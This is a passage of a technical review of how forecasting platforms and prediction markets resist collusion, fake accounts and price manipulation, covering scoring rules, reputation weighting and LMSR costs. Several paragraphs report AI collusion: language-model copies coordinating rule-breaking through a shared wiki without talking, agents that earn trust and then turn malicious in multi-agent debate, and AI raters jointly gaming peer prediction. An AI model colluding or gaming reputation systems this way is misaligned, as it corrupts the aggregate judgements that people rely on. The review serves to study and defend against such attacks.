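Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) point out in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* that this kind of collusion prevents the platform from telling whether the experts disagreed or which of them was accurate, even though the two reports of 0.6 leave the mean unchanged. In their example, three experts who believe 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 all report 0.6 and gain 0.14 between them. A published median would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The three would also gain from any shared report from 0.546 to 0.637. If they wanted a high figure, they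 could all report 0.63, which would raise the mean by 0.03 and still earn them more than honest reports would.

No strictly proper rule that scores each expert separately can prevent this. Neyman and Roughgarden solved the problem by making each expert's payment depend on the other reports as well. With two experts, the platform can pay each one their own score minus the other's. The total is always zero, so they have nothing to gain by colluding. With m experts, the payment is

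own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average report + α × the probability that this average gave to the actual outcome

Here the quadratic score runs from −1 to 1. An expert's own report affects only the first term, so honesty is still best for anyone acting alone. If everyone else's reports stay the same, the first two terms make a coalition's total depend only on the average of its reports, so its members gain nothing by all reporting their mean. The α term ensures that any change in that average lowers the coalition's total in at least one outcome. On a yes-or-no question, α can be any negative number or any number that is at least 4(m − 1)².

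This rules out collusion that never loses, but experts can still collude to raise their expected payment. On a question with three experts who all believe 50%, each can expect to earn 1.5 more if all three report 100%. An operator who controlled the three accounts would have good reason to take that gamble. Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether any strictly proper payment scheme can prevent this kind of collusion. Their scheme also becomes unwieldy with many experts. With 101, it gives the accuracy of the others' average 10,000 times the weight of an expert's own accuracy.

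### Contests with a prize for the best forecaster

Many forecasting contests reward only the people at the top of the ranking, which can give forecasters a reason to misreport. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two forecasters who put the probability of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they instead report a number above 0.9, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

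Some contestants choose their forecasts strategically. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. He modelled both the games and his rivals' likely forecasts, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Kaggle allowed two entries per person in that contest. Extra entries are valuable because an operator can use them to bet on different outcomes. On a single yes-or-no question, an operator with two accounts can enter 0% in one and 100% in the other, and one of them will get a perfect score. Covering every combination of answers to ten questions takes 1,024 accounts. The operator can fill them all in with software and needs no knowledge of the subject, so the only obstacle is opening the accounts.

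Exaggeration doesn't always make the combined forecast worse. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and co-authors in which a simple average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. But more sophisticated aggregators usually beat simple averaging, and they can make better use of honest reports.

A contest that always picks the same winner from the same reports and outcomes can't make honesty strictly best. It has only a limited number of possible winners, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some misreports must do just as well as the truth. Witkowski and colleagues therefore draw the winner by lottery. With n entrants and scores between 0 and 1, each entrant's chance of winning is

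1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

An entrant's chance of winning rises in proportion to their own score, so honest reporting maximises both the expected score and the chance of winning. In the example, the forecaster who believes the probability is 80% expects to win 50.5% of the time by reporting it honestly and 48.5% of the time by reporting 100%. Honesty remains the best strategy whatever the entrants believe about one another and however they feel about risk.

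More accurate forecasters have a better chance in this lottery, but with n entrants nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, which is 2% in a contest with 100 entrants. A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honesty is guaranteed to be best only if entrants believe the questions' results are independent, which would be a poor assumption for 50 state races in the same election.

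Neither version protects against fake accounts. Every entry starts with a 1/n chance of winning the prize, so an operator who submits ten of 100 equally accurate entries has a 10% chance.

### Making forecasters stake money

A platform can remove the reward for extra accounts by making payments depend on the money behind a forecast. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, designed a betting pool in which each participant submits a forecast and a wager. After the event, each receives a net payoff of

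own wager × (own quadratic score − the wager-weighted average score)

Suppose Alex, Bailey and Cedar each bet $10 on their forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20%. If the event happens, their scores are 0.96, 0.84 and 0.36, with an average of 0.72. Alex gains $2.40, Bailey gains $1.20 and Cedar loses $3.60. The pool needs no subsidy, and nobody can lose more than they bet.

If Cedar had put $1 on the same forecast from each of ten accounts, each account would have lost 36 cents, and the total loss would have been the same. Lambert and colleagues call a rule with this property sybilproof. Entering different forecasts in the ten accounts wouldn't help on average either, because each dollar's expected return is highest on the forecast Cedar believes.

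Lambert and colleagues proved that, under a smoothness condition, this rule is essentially the only one that is sybilproof, treats participants alike, depends only on each person's share of the pool, and pays people more for being closer to the truth and less when others are closer. Their proof assumes that participants don't revise their beliefs in response to other people's bets. If they do, there is a slight bias, which vanishes as each participant's share of the total wealth shrinks.

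Even if payments are sybilproof, the published forecast may not be. If the platform publishes an ordinary median, Cedar's ten $1 accounts count as ten forecasts but cost no more than one $10 account. To prevent this, the platform would have to weight forecasts by money, as market prices do.

*Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues, 2014) shows that people who know nothing about the event can make a guaranteed profit from the pool. If Cedar had copied the average of Alex's and Bailey's forecasts, 70%, Cedar would have gained about 7 cents in either outcome. This requires knowing the other forecasts, so a platform can make it harder by keeping them secret until betting closes. The paper also presents rules that let the organiser keep this profit. Some of these rules are still sybilproof and reward honesty, but the organiser no longer breaks even exactly,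 and a participant may expect to earn more when a rival's forecast improves.

Some desirable properties can't be combined at all. Freeman and Pennock (2018), in *An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism*, discuss a proof that no betting rule can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- Honest participants never expect to lose money.
- Nobody can gain by misreporting.
- The organiser never makes a loss.
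- Participants have no mutually attractive side bets left to make.

Lambert and colleagues' pool fails the last condition, because only a few dollars change hands even though Alex and Cedar disagree strongly and have staked $10 each. Freeman and Pennock argue that real betting systems usually satisfy this condition because people come to trade. They examine a version of racetrack betting that is sybilproof but sometimes rewards misreporting. In their example, three people who believe an event's probability is 0.4, 0.67 and 0.8 respectively bet $1 each. The middle bettor expects to gain nothing by reporting honestly and about 6 cents by reporting 0.6. In simulations with real contest forecasts, opportunities to gain by misreporting were rare and mostly disappeared as the number of bettors grew.

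A sponsor can instead accept a loss. The LMSR does this by paying each trader according to how much their forecast improves on the previous trader's logarithmic score.

### Questions that never resolve

All of these rules need an outcome, which deliberation tools lack. To pay people for honestly judging whether a summary of a debate is fair, for example, a platform has to compare their answers with other people's. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to do this called peer prediction, which treats each answer as a forecast of what another rater will say and scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

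Suppose half of all summaries are accurate, and raters independently judge them correctly 80% of the time. A rater who finds a summary accurate should expect a 68% chance that another honest rater will call it accurate. A rater who finds it inaccurate should expect a 32% chance. The platform converts each answer into the matching forecast, 68% or 32%, and scores it against the answer of a randomly chosen peer. If the peer is honest, an honest answer earns 0.78 on average under the quadratic rule and a false one earns 0.65.

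However, if all the raters answer "accurate" without reading anything, they each earn 0.90. They therefore earn more by colluding than by rating honestly, and the platform has no outcome that could expose the collusion. A smaller bloc can also give honest raters a reason to misreport. If more than about 26% of the possible peers always answer "accurate", a randomly chosen peer is more likely than not to give that answer even when the summary seems wrong. An honest rater who knew this would earn more by answering "accurate" too.

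Copies of one AI model could unintentionally have the same effect. If they all make the same mistake about a summary, they agree with one another, so each earns 0.90, just as if they had all been right. A rater that notices the mistake and reports it earns only 0.54.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models, and reports that the method resists deception even without a stronger model as judge. But the paper's theorems cover only a model that deceives alone, and collusion remains an open problem.

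Monad, a blockchain company, describes a related design on its blog. Participants report probabilities one after another, and a random draw after each report decides whether the process stops. The platform then scores participants against the final report, which should reflect the information in all the earlier ones. Nobody knows in advance who will report last, so holding back information until the end is risky. But if accounts report in random order, an operator who controls a third of them has about a one-in-three chance of making the final report, which determines everyone else's score.

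AI agents may not need to communicate to collude. In *More than Independent* (2026), copies of a language model played a game in which they could break the rules by passing quiz answers to one another through a shared wiki. To succeed, they had to guess which page titles the other players would choose, and nobody told them that those players were copies of the same model. Across five models, the average collusion rate rose from 17% in pairs to 56% among 128 copies.

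The game didn't involve peer prediction, but peer prediction rewards the same thing, guessing what a copy would answer. Groups of different models colluded less than the weighted average of the single-model groups, which suggests a platform should draw its AI raters from several models. Testing raters in pairs would be a poor safety check for a large platform. Results from pairs closely predicted the collusion rate in groups of up to 16 copies, but in groups of 32 or more the agents colluded more than predicted, because they could also follow what earlier copies had written.

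## Weighting forecasters by their track record

A platform can make newcomers earn their influence by giving more weight to accounts that have been accurate in the past. An operator who opened 500 accounts this morning would then have very little influence, because none of them would have a record. The election site FiveThirtyEight did something similar with opinion polls, rating pollsters on past performance and giving the better ones more weight in its forecasts (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, 2017).

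### Multiplicative weights

The best-known way to turn a record into a weight is the multiplicative weights method, which Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace through several fields. Every forecaster starts with a weight of 1, and the platform publishes the weighted average of their forecasts. After the outcome, it multiplies each weight by

1 − η × loss

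Here the loss is the forecast's squared error. The learning rate η, which is at most 0.5, controls how quickly an inaccurate forecaster's weight falls.

Suppose Alex, Bailey and Cedar forecast 80%, 60% and 20% with equal weights, so the platform publishes 53%. The event happens, and their losses are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64. With η at 0.5, their weights become 0.98, 0.92 and 0.68. If they give the same forecasts on the next question, the platform publishes 57%. After ten questions with the same forecasts and outcome, Cedar holds less than 2% of the total weight and the platform publishes 72%.

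The method comes with a guarantee about regret, which here means the platform's total loss minus that of the best single forecaster. With n forecasters, the platform's total loss over any series of questions is at most

(1 + η) × the best forecaster's total loss + ln(n) / η

The proof tracks the total weight, which shrinks whenever the weighted forecasters do badly but can't fall below the best forecaster's weight. The platform therefore can't keep doing badly while one forecaster does well. With a suitable η, regret over T questions grows at most in proportion to √(T ln n), so the average regret per question shrinks towards zero.

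False accounts affect this bound only through ln(n). When η is 0.5, going from 20 accounts to 20,000 raises the bound by about 14, even if all the new accounts lie. But the bound limits only the total loss, and a loss of 14 is enough for the platform to be completely wrong on 14 questions of the attacker's choice.

The method also needs a rule for newcomers. Weights never rise, so Alex's has fallen to 0.82 even after ten good forecasts. If Cedar came back under a new name and started with a weight of 1, the new account would be the most influential on the platform.

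### The influence limiter

The algorithm in Resnick and Sami's *The influence limiter* (2007) gives newcomers almost no influence. They designed it for recommender systems, which suggest films or articles based on other users' ratings, but it also works for forecasts.

Accounts report one after another. If the forecast stands at q and an account with reputation R reports r, the platform moves the forecast to

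q + β × (r − q), where β is R or 1, whichever is smaller

After the outcome, the account's reputation changes by

β × (squared error of q − squared error of r)

An account therefore gains reputation only by improving on the forecast it found. Copying that forecast earns nothing.

Every account starts with a reputation of c/n, where n is the number of false accounts the platform's operators want to withstand and c is the total damage they will accept. Resnick and Sami's summary of this work, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), states that an attacker with up to n accounts can't add more than c to the total error across all questions. Each account can do at most c/n in net damage, and the guarantee holds regardless of how many of the other participants are honest.

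The proof has two steps:

- An account can lose at most β on a question, and β is never more than its reputation, so its reputation can't fall below zero.
- The new forecast is a mixture of q and r. Squared error curves upwards, so the mixture's error is at most the same mixture of the two errors. The account therefore improves the forecast by at least as much as its reputation rises, and harms it by no more than its reputation falls.

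An account starts with c/n and can't go below zero, so its harm can exceed its help by at most c/n. Across n accounts, the total excess is at most c.

Suppose a platform accepts total damage of 0.1 from 100 false accounts, so each account starts with a reputation of 0.001. The forecast stands at 0.20 and the event won't happen. Five new accounts entering 0.99 would raise the plain mean of 20 honest forecasts to 0.36, but with their influence limited by reputation, they raise the platform's forecast only to 0.204. All 100 accounts raise it to 0.28 and add 0.036 to the squared error. Afterwards, each has less than a tenth of its starting reputation left.

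Honest newcomers face the same limit. If the published figure is 50% on every question and a newcomer can correctly say 90% or 10% instead, the newcomer's reputation grows by 24% when the likelier outcome occurs and falls by 56% when it doesn't. At the typical rate of growth, the newcomer needs about 62 questions to reach full influence, and until then the platform wastes most of what the newcomer knows. Preparing for 10,000 false accounts instead of 100 would lengthen the wait to about 103 questions. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest participant is at most proportional to log(n/c).

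In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, Resnick and Sami (2008) showed that no algorithm can avoid this kind of loss. Any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information proportional to log(n/c) from every genuine participant. The proof uses accounts that guess at random. If 1,024 accounts guess the answers to ten evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, about one will get them all right, and its record will look just like an expert's. More accounts produce longer lucky streaks, so the platform has to wait longer before trusting anyone. If an attacker can open unlimited accounts, a system that is robust against them has to ignore every participant.

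The guarantee covers only immediate damage. An early false report might persuade honest forecasters to move the figure further in the wrong direction, and the limiter would count that movement against them. Resnick and Sami left this problem open.

### When forecasters want more weight

Even forecasters who don't care about the published figure may misreport to gain weight. In an example from Roughgarden and Schrijvers, a platform updates weights by absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, which FiveThirtyEight used as its main measure of pollsters. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 49% chance expects to keep the most weight by reporting 0%. If a second forecaster is certain that the event will happen and reports 100%, the two reports are tied, although the forecasters' beliefs clearly favour a yes.

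"Online Prediction with Selfish Experts" proves that honesty maximises a forecaster's expected weight exactly when the update multiplies weights by a proper scoring rule. Multiplicative weights with squared error meet this condition, but with absolute error forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate. A platform that must answer yes or no can then, in the worst case, lose four times as much as the best forecaster's true beliefs would have lost, compared with twice as much when forecasters are honest. An update based on the spherical rule, which is a proper score, guarantees a factor of about 3.4, but no truthful update of this type can guarantee a factor of two.

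The difference also appeared in a less hostile simulation, in which ten experts switched between being well informed and badly informed. After 200,000 questions, the platform's loss was 14% higher than the best expert's under the standard rule and about 0.3% higher under the truthful rules.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers also proved that honesty maximises a group's combined expected weight. This is compatible with Chun and Shachter's finding that groups gain from submitting a shared report, because the two results measure the group's weight differently. Roughgarden and Schrijvers add up the weight each member expects under their own beliefs, and a shared report lowers that sum. An operator who owns all the accounts cares about the total weight they will actually have, which a shared report can raise whichever outcome occurs.

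Freeman, Pennock and colleagues point out in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) that scoring by squared error doesn't guarantee honest reports when forecasters care about their share of the total weight. Suppose one of 25 equally weighted forecasters believes 50% and the other 24 report 0%. If the event happens, the others lose half their weight (with η at 0.5), so any weight the forecaster keeps is a larger share of the total. The forecaster maximizes its expected share by reporting about 65%, although this raises the share only from 5.16% to 5.22%.

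Freeman and colleagues removed this incentive by comparing each forecaster with the group. Under their Weighted-Score Update,

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

On the first question of the earlier example, Alex, Bailey and Cedar each start with a third of the weight and end with 37%, 35% and 27%. The method is Lambert and colleagues' betting pool with weight in place of money, where each forecaster stakes a fraction η of their weight. The weights always add up to 1, so a forecaster can't gain by changing the total. With a suitable η, regret over T questions and K forecasters is at most 2√(T ln K), which grows at the same rate as the bound for ordinary multiplicative weights.

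Tests on FiveThirtyEight's contest for predicting American football games suggest that an honesty guarantee reduces accuracy only slightly. Over a season of 267 games, the new rule performed almost identically to multiplicative weights on the same forecasts. Hedge, a related method with no honesty guarantee, did better than both.

The Weighted-Score Update makes honesty optimal only for forecasters who care about nothing beyond their weight on the next question. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) extended the result to forecasters who care about any later question. Its method adapts Witkowski and colleagues' contest, which holds a lottery for each question, and also assumes that the questions are independent. Each round, the method redraws the lotteries for all past questions and follows the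 forecaster who wins the most.

This stronger guarantee is more sensitive to false accounts. The regret bound grows with the square root of the number of forecasters, so going from 20 accounts to 2,000 multiplies the bound by ten, while the bound for the Weighted-Score Update rises by only about 60%.

### Accounts that wait

All of these incentive results assume that forecasters value influence for its own sake. An operator with an outside stake in one question may want influence only to sway that forecast. Its accounts can forecast honestly for months, just as an operator could build up rating histories on Community Notes, and then all misreport on that question.

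*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) analyses a version of this attack with two experts. One is honest and right with a fixed probability, say 80%. The other, the attacker, knows every outcome and wants the platform to err. If the attacker plans all its lies in advance, it soon loses its weight, and the platform's long-run error rate is 20%, the same as the honest expert's.

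An attacker can do more damage by tracking its own weight. Suppose a mistake halves an expert's weight. The attacker lies when it holds half the total weight, and if the honest expert is right, the attacker's share falls to a third. The attacker then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores the attacker's share to a half, and lies again. This raises the long-run error to about 22.7%, and no strategy can raise it above 36%. An adaptive version of multiplicative weights brings the long-run error back to 20%.

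A good long-run average does little to protect a platform with one important question, because being completely wrong once in 1,000 questions adds only 0.001 to the average loss. Similarly, the regret bound for multiplicative weights still holds over the whole series under the patient attack, but it allows a complete error on the important question.

The attack is simpler if forecasters can choose to answer only easy questions. Suppose one account enters 99% on 50 near-certainties that all come true. With η at 0.5, its weight stays above 0.99. A skilled forecaster who enters 80% on 50 harder questions and is right on 40 of them ends with a weight of 0.009. The first account has about 100 times as much influence on the next question, although it has shown almost no skill.

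The influence limiter closes that route, because an account earns almost nothing when the published figure is already near 99%. Its damage bound also holds against an attacker who builds up reputation first, but it covers only net damage across all questions. An account with a reputation of 1 can move the forecast from 0.20 to 0.99 on its own. If the event doesn't happen, that adds 0.94 to the squared error, less than the account must have removed on earlier questions to earn its reputation. An operator would gladly improve forecasts about football in exchange for distorting one that could move an election.

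Capable AI forecasters make good track records easier to build. A good record used to require a skilled person who forecast consistently, and few people did. In Freeman and colleagues' football data, only 302 of the 15,702 participants in the 2018–2019 season forecast every game. Software can answer every question from hundreds of accounts, and the best bots are now about as accurate as professional forecasters. Under multiplicative weights, each copy of a good model gets the full weight of a good forecaster.

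Copies don't multiply reputation in the same way under the influence limiter, because their combined gains can't exceed the improvement they make together. But they do reach a given combined reputation sooner. In the earlier example, one good forecaster starting at 0.001 needed about 62 questions to reach a reputation of 1. A hundred copies start with 0.1 between them and reach a combined reputation of 1 after about 30 questions. Together they could then move a forecast from 0.20 to 0.70. Accounts that react quickly also have an advantage, because the first to respond to public news gets the credit for the forecast's movement.

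Systems made up entirely of AI agents face the same attack. In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, discuss their answers and combine them. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where ten agents solve a geometry problem, and three trusted agents give a wrong answer and outvote the seven honest ones. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tests a scheme that sets trust weights from ten warm-up questions and then freezes the weights. An agent that turned malicious on the eleventh question would keep its influence for the rest of the run.

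### Limiting what a good record can buy

A platform can require more reputation for the same influence on important questions. Suppose it gives a question an importance of v, divides each account's reputation by v to set the account's influence there, and multiplies the resulting gain or loss by v. The influence limiter's proof then holds for damage weighted by importance. On a question with an importance of 10, an account with a reputation of 1 could move the forecast from 0.20 only to 0.28. The same limit applies to honest experts, so the platform would make less use of their knowledge on more important questions. The platform would also have to recognise an important question when it opens, perhaps months before anyone knows that a decision will depend on it.

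Keeping a separate reputation for each subject would stop an account from using a football record to influence an election forecast. *AgentReputation* (2026) argues for this approach with AI agents, on the grounds that skill at debugging shouldn't count as evidence of skill at security auditing. But honest forecasters would have to start again in every subject. The forecaster who needed 62 questions to earn full influence would need another 62 in each new subject, and a small subject may never have that many.

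Caps limit how far any one account can move the forecast. If no account could move it by more than a tenth of the way to its own report, a single trusted account could raise it from 0.20 to 0.28, but ten could raise it to 0.71. Zhang and colleagues therefore cap the combined influence of all agents that run on the same model. They also check each answer before counting it, using a small language model and the level of agreement among the other agents. On a set of mathematics problems, their system averaged 62% accuracy under attack, against 54% for the best alternative, and it beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack conditions.

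These defences would be harder to use on a public forecasting site. Zhang and colleagues assume that the system knows which model each agent runs on, but an operator can hide this by using ordinary accounts. Forecasts also can't be checked until the event is decided, whereas a verifier can check a mathematical argument immediately. Until then, agreement with the crowd is a poor test, because an honest insider with new information would also disagree with the crowd.

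## What it costs to move a market price

Prediction markets weight opinions by money, so a newcomer with enough cash can influence the price without first building a track record. The market's protections are the cost of moving the price and the chance that other traders will move it back.

### The LMSR formulas

An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price and moves it by a fixed formula after each trade. The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), to work even when traders are scarce. It acts as a simple scoring rule in a thin market and as a market maker in a busy one (Hanson 2003, *Combinatorial Information Market Design*). Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, call the LMSR the de facto standard for automated prediction markets.

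The market maker sells a $1 contract on each outcome. Let qᵢ be the number of contracts on outcome i that traders hold. The market maker calculates

C(q) = b × ln(Σ e^(qᵢ/b))

where b is a positive number chosen by the market's sponsor. A trader whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of contract i is the rate at which C rises as traders buy more of it:

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / Σ e^(qⱼ/b)

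Suppose a trader in a yes-or-no market buys Yes contracts until their price rises from p to r. The price of No falls from 1 − p to 1 − r. Nobody has bought or sold No contracts, so the top of the fraction for No is unchanged and the sum at the bottom must have grown by a factor of (1 − p)/(1 − r). C is b times the logarithm of that sum, so the purchase costs

b × ln((1 − p) / (1 − r))

The trader loses all of this if the event doesn't happen and gains b × ln(r/p) if it does. Both amounts are b times the change in the logarithmic score.

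If p is the true probability, the trader's average loss is b times

p × ln(p/r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of r from p, which measures how badly r describes an event whose true probability is p. It is zero when r equals p and grows without limit as r approaches 0 or 1. For small moves it is close to (r − p)² / (2p(1 − p)), so halving a distortion cuts the average loss to about a quarter.

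The table shows the costs when b is 100 and the price starts at its true value of 0.50.

| New price | Cost of moving it there | Average loss | Cost for someone else to move it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $10.54 | $0.50 | $9.53 |
| 0.60 | $22.31 | $2.04 | $18.23 |
| 0.75 | $69.31 | $14.38 | $40.55 |
| 0.90 | $160.94 | $51.08 | $58.78 |
| 0.99 | $391.20 | $161.45 | $68.31 |

A trader who moves the price back spends less than the manipulator spent distorting it, because No contracts are underpriced when the trader buys them. The trader's expected gain equals the manipulator's average loss.

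### Choosing b

The sponsor pays for the market maker's losses. If m outcomes start at equal prices, those losses are at most b × ln(m), or $69.31 for a yes-or-no market with b at 100. They reach this maximum if traders push the price of the correct outcome to $1.

A larger b makes manipulation more expensive, but it also makes it harder for honest traders to move the price. With b at 100, an honest trader with $50 can move the price from 0.50 to 0.70. With b at 10,000, the same $50 moves it only to 0.5025, and the sponsor can lose up to $6,931. Chen and Pennock describe setting b as more art than science.

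The sponsor may need a very large b to deter a trader like Cedar, who was promised $1,000 for every point the forecast falls. If b is 100 and Cedar trades last, Cedar profits most by pushing the price from 0.50 to about 0.0005. The trade loses $311 on average, but the promised payment is almost $50,000. To limit Cedar to a one-point move, the sponsor would need a b of about $2.5 million and would risk losing $1.7 million.

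The LessWrong post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that b should reflect a question's importance and might fall once key information becomes public. Lowering b would save the sponsor money but make the price cheaper to distort, perhaps just as the question attracts attention. Chen and Pennock describe a version by Othman and co-authors in which b grows with the number of contracts that traders have bought. The sponsor then doesn't have to guess how busy the market will be, but an attacker who arrives early can still move the price cheaply.

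### Order books

Polymarket and Kalshi use order books, in which traders post offers to buy or sell a certain number of contracts at a certain price. The cost of moving the price depends on the offers waiting at that moment.

Suppose the highest bid for a contract is 49 cents, and traders are offering 1,000 contracts at 51 cents, 2,000 at 54, 1,000 at 58 and more at 61. Buying everything below 61 cents costs $2,170. If the event has a 50% chance, those 4,000 contracts are worth $2,000 on average, so the buyer expects to lose $170.

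The latest trade was at 58 cents, but the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer is only 55. To raise the midpoint to 60, the manipulator must also bid 59 cents, and anyone who thinks that price is too high can sell to them. The displayed price can also mislead buyers. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026), a test of trading strategies, points out that in thin markets a trader may not be able to get the quantity they want at that price.

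Fees add to the cost. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) gives Kalshi's fee as 0.07 × C × p(1 − p), rounded up, where C is the number of contracts and p is the price. In the example, fees come to about $69, which raises the expected loss to $239. But people who correct prices also pay fees. At a price of 50 cents, the fee is 1.75 cents per contract, so correcting an error smaller than that isn't worthwhile.

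*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) examined 600 Polymarket markets and found a median gap between bids and offers of about 4% of the price for contracts trading between 40 and 60 cents, and 13% to 18% for contracts below 10 cents. Offers were spread fairly evenly across prices instead of bunched at the best one, so a manipulator would keep running into more offers as the price moved. Dubach also cites a study of the 2024 presidential election market, in which a given trade moved the price roughly a tenth as much once the market had matured.

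Some estimates of price impact are unreliable because they rely on inferring whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. Dubach found that inferences from Polymarket's public order-book feed were right only about 59% of the time. When he used blockchain records instead, the sign of the estimated price impact reversed in 60% of the busiest markets he could compare in one week, and in 43% in another.

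*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) uses blockchain records to estimate the cost of getting a distorted price into the news. It divides the net trading that typically accompanied a five-point price change by the share of such changes that were followed by a press citation within seven days. The result is about $0.7 million to $1.0 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because obscure markets were cheaper to move but journalists cited them proportionally less often.

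A manipulator could lose less than this total, because the contracts they buy may pay out and because journalists might happen to notice a single attempt, which costs far less. Markets were cited about 33% more often in the days after a sharp move than at other times, but this doesn't show that distorting a price would cause coverage, since the same news may have both moved the price and prompted the articles.

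### Moving a price and holding it there

If nobody else trades, a temporary distortion under the LMSR is free. The formula depends only on how many contracts traders hold, so a manipulator who spends $160.94 to move the price from 0.50 to 0.90 can sell the contracts back for $160.94 an hour later. On an order book, the manipulator would lose the gap between bids and offers.

Holding the price is expensive when other traders respond. Each time they push it back to 0.50, the manipulator has to spend another $160.94 to restore the manipulated price. Ten rounds cost $1,609, of which the manipulator loses $511 on average. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that the sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last prices, so this loss goes to the traders who corrected the price and not to the sponsor.

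Decision-makers can make a brief distortion less useful to a manipulator by relying on an average price. Chen and colleagues describe a pilot at GE Energy in which employees traded contracts on new technology ideas, and the company funded the ideas whose contracts had the highest average price over the last five days. However, Bayesian Investor's *manipulating futures markets* (2004) argues that an experienced trader trying to manipulate a price would avoid pushing it suddenly from 55 to 10 and would use a slower, cheaper strategy.

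### How a manipulator can improve accuracy

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that the profit from correcting manipulators can make prices more accurate on average. The paper adapts a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle, in which informed traders know something about a contract's value and noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees the total of all orders, but not who placed them, and sets the price at its best estimate of the value. Because the market maker can't tell the two groups' orders apart, informed traders profit at the noise traders' expense.

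Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator who wants the price close to a private target and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the price's distance from it. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and how widely it varies. They can allow for the average, so it doesn't affect prices. The unpredictable part of the target acts like extra noise, which makes information more profitable and encourages more traders to acquire it.

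A version of Kyle's model with several informed traders illustrates the effect. Suppose noise orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts, the contract's value has a standard deviation of 20 cents, and learning the value costs $35. If N traders learn it, each earns an average of

1,000 × $0.20 / ((N + 1) × √N)

before research costs, and the price removes N/(N + 1) of the uncertainty about the value, measured by its variance. Two informed traders earn $47 each. A third would reduce that to $29, less than the cost of research, so only two take part and the price removes two-thirds of the uncertainty.

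If a manipulator's unpredictable orders raise the standard deviation of the noise to 2,000 contracts, four informed traders can earn $40 each, and the price removes four-fifths of the uncertainty.

The result concerns average accuracy, so any one attempt may still succeed. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that a manipulator can move the price when others think the trades might reflect real information and don't know how eager the manipulator is. He was replying to the writer Matt Yglesias, who had suggested that polluters might willingly lose money on a climate market to weaken support for clean-energy laws. Hanson argued that known manipulators with plenty of money would attract better-informed traders, though he conceded that this wasn't an absolute guarantee. A legislature could still happen to vote while a successful manipulation was distorting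 the price.

### Whether anyone will correct the price

Informed traders need enough capital to respond. In the example, the original two traders would have to trade twice as heavily to keep the price as accurate as before. If they couldn't, and nobody joined them, the price would remove only a third of the uncertainty. Hanson and Oprea's earlier draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), states that the model assumes traders are indifferent to risk. Bayesian Investor calls this unrealistic. The assumption is more plausible if the bets are small compared with traders' wealth, but a rich manipulator can make the necessary bets large.

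Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated markets with large, biased traders. These traders moved prices in proportion to their share of the market's capital, and the distortion lasted longer when other traders learned slowly or followed the crowd. Thin markets are vulnerable because one trader can supply much of the capital. The 24 House contracts that Crane and Strumpf studied drew about $10,000 on average, so a single wealthy trader could have outspent everyone else.

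Cheap AI traders would help by lowering the cost of research. If learning the contract's value cost $15 in the example, four traders would pay to learn it even without a manipulator. But software doesn't supply capital, and agents built on the same model may share an error. If they all overestimated the value by ten cents, they would push the price towards the wrong figure and trade against anyone who tried to correct it.

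Correction also takes time. A manipulator who makes the last trade before a decision faces no response, and a thin market may go days without an informed trader. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this by trading in real markets and found some effects still visible after 60 days. AI agents can watch thousands of small markets around the clock, which should shorten the delay wherever the potential profit exceeds the cost of running them, but a manipulator can use the same software to distort the price again.

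### Informed traders who wait or bluff

Under the LMSR, an informed trader who trades only once does best by trading honestly, but one who can trade again may profit by withholding information at first, or by misleading other traders and then correcting the resulting price errors.

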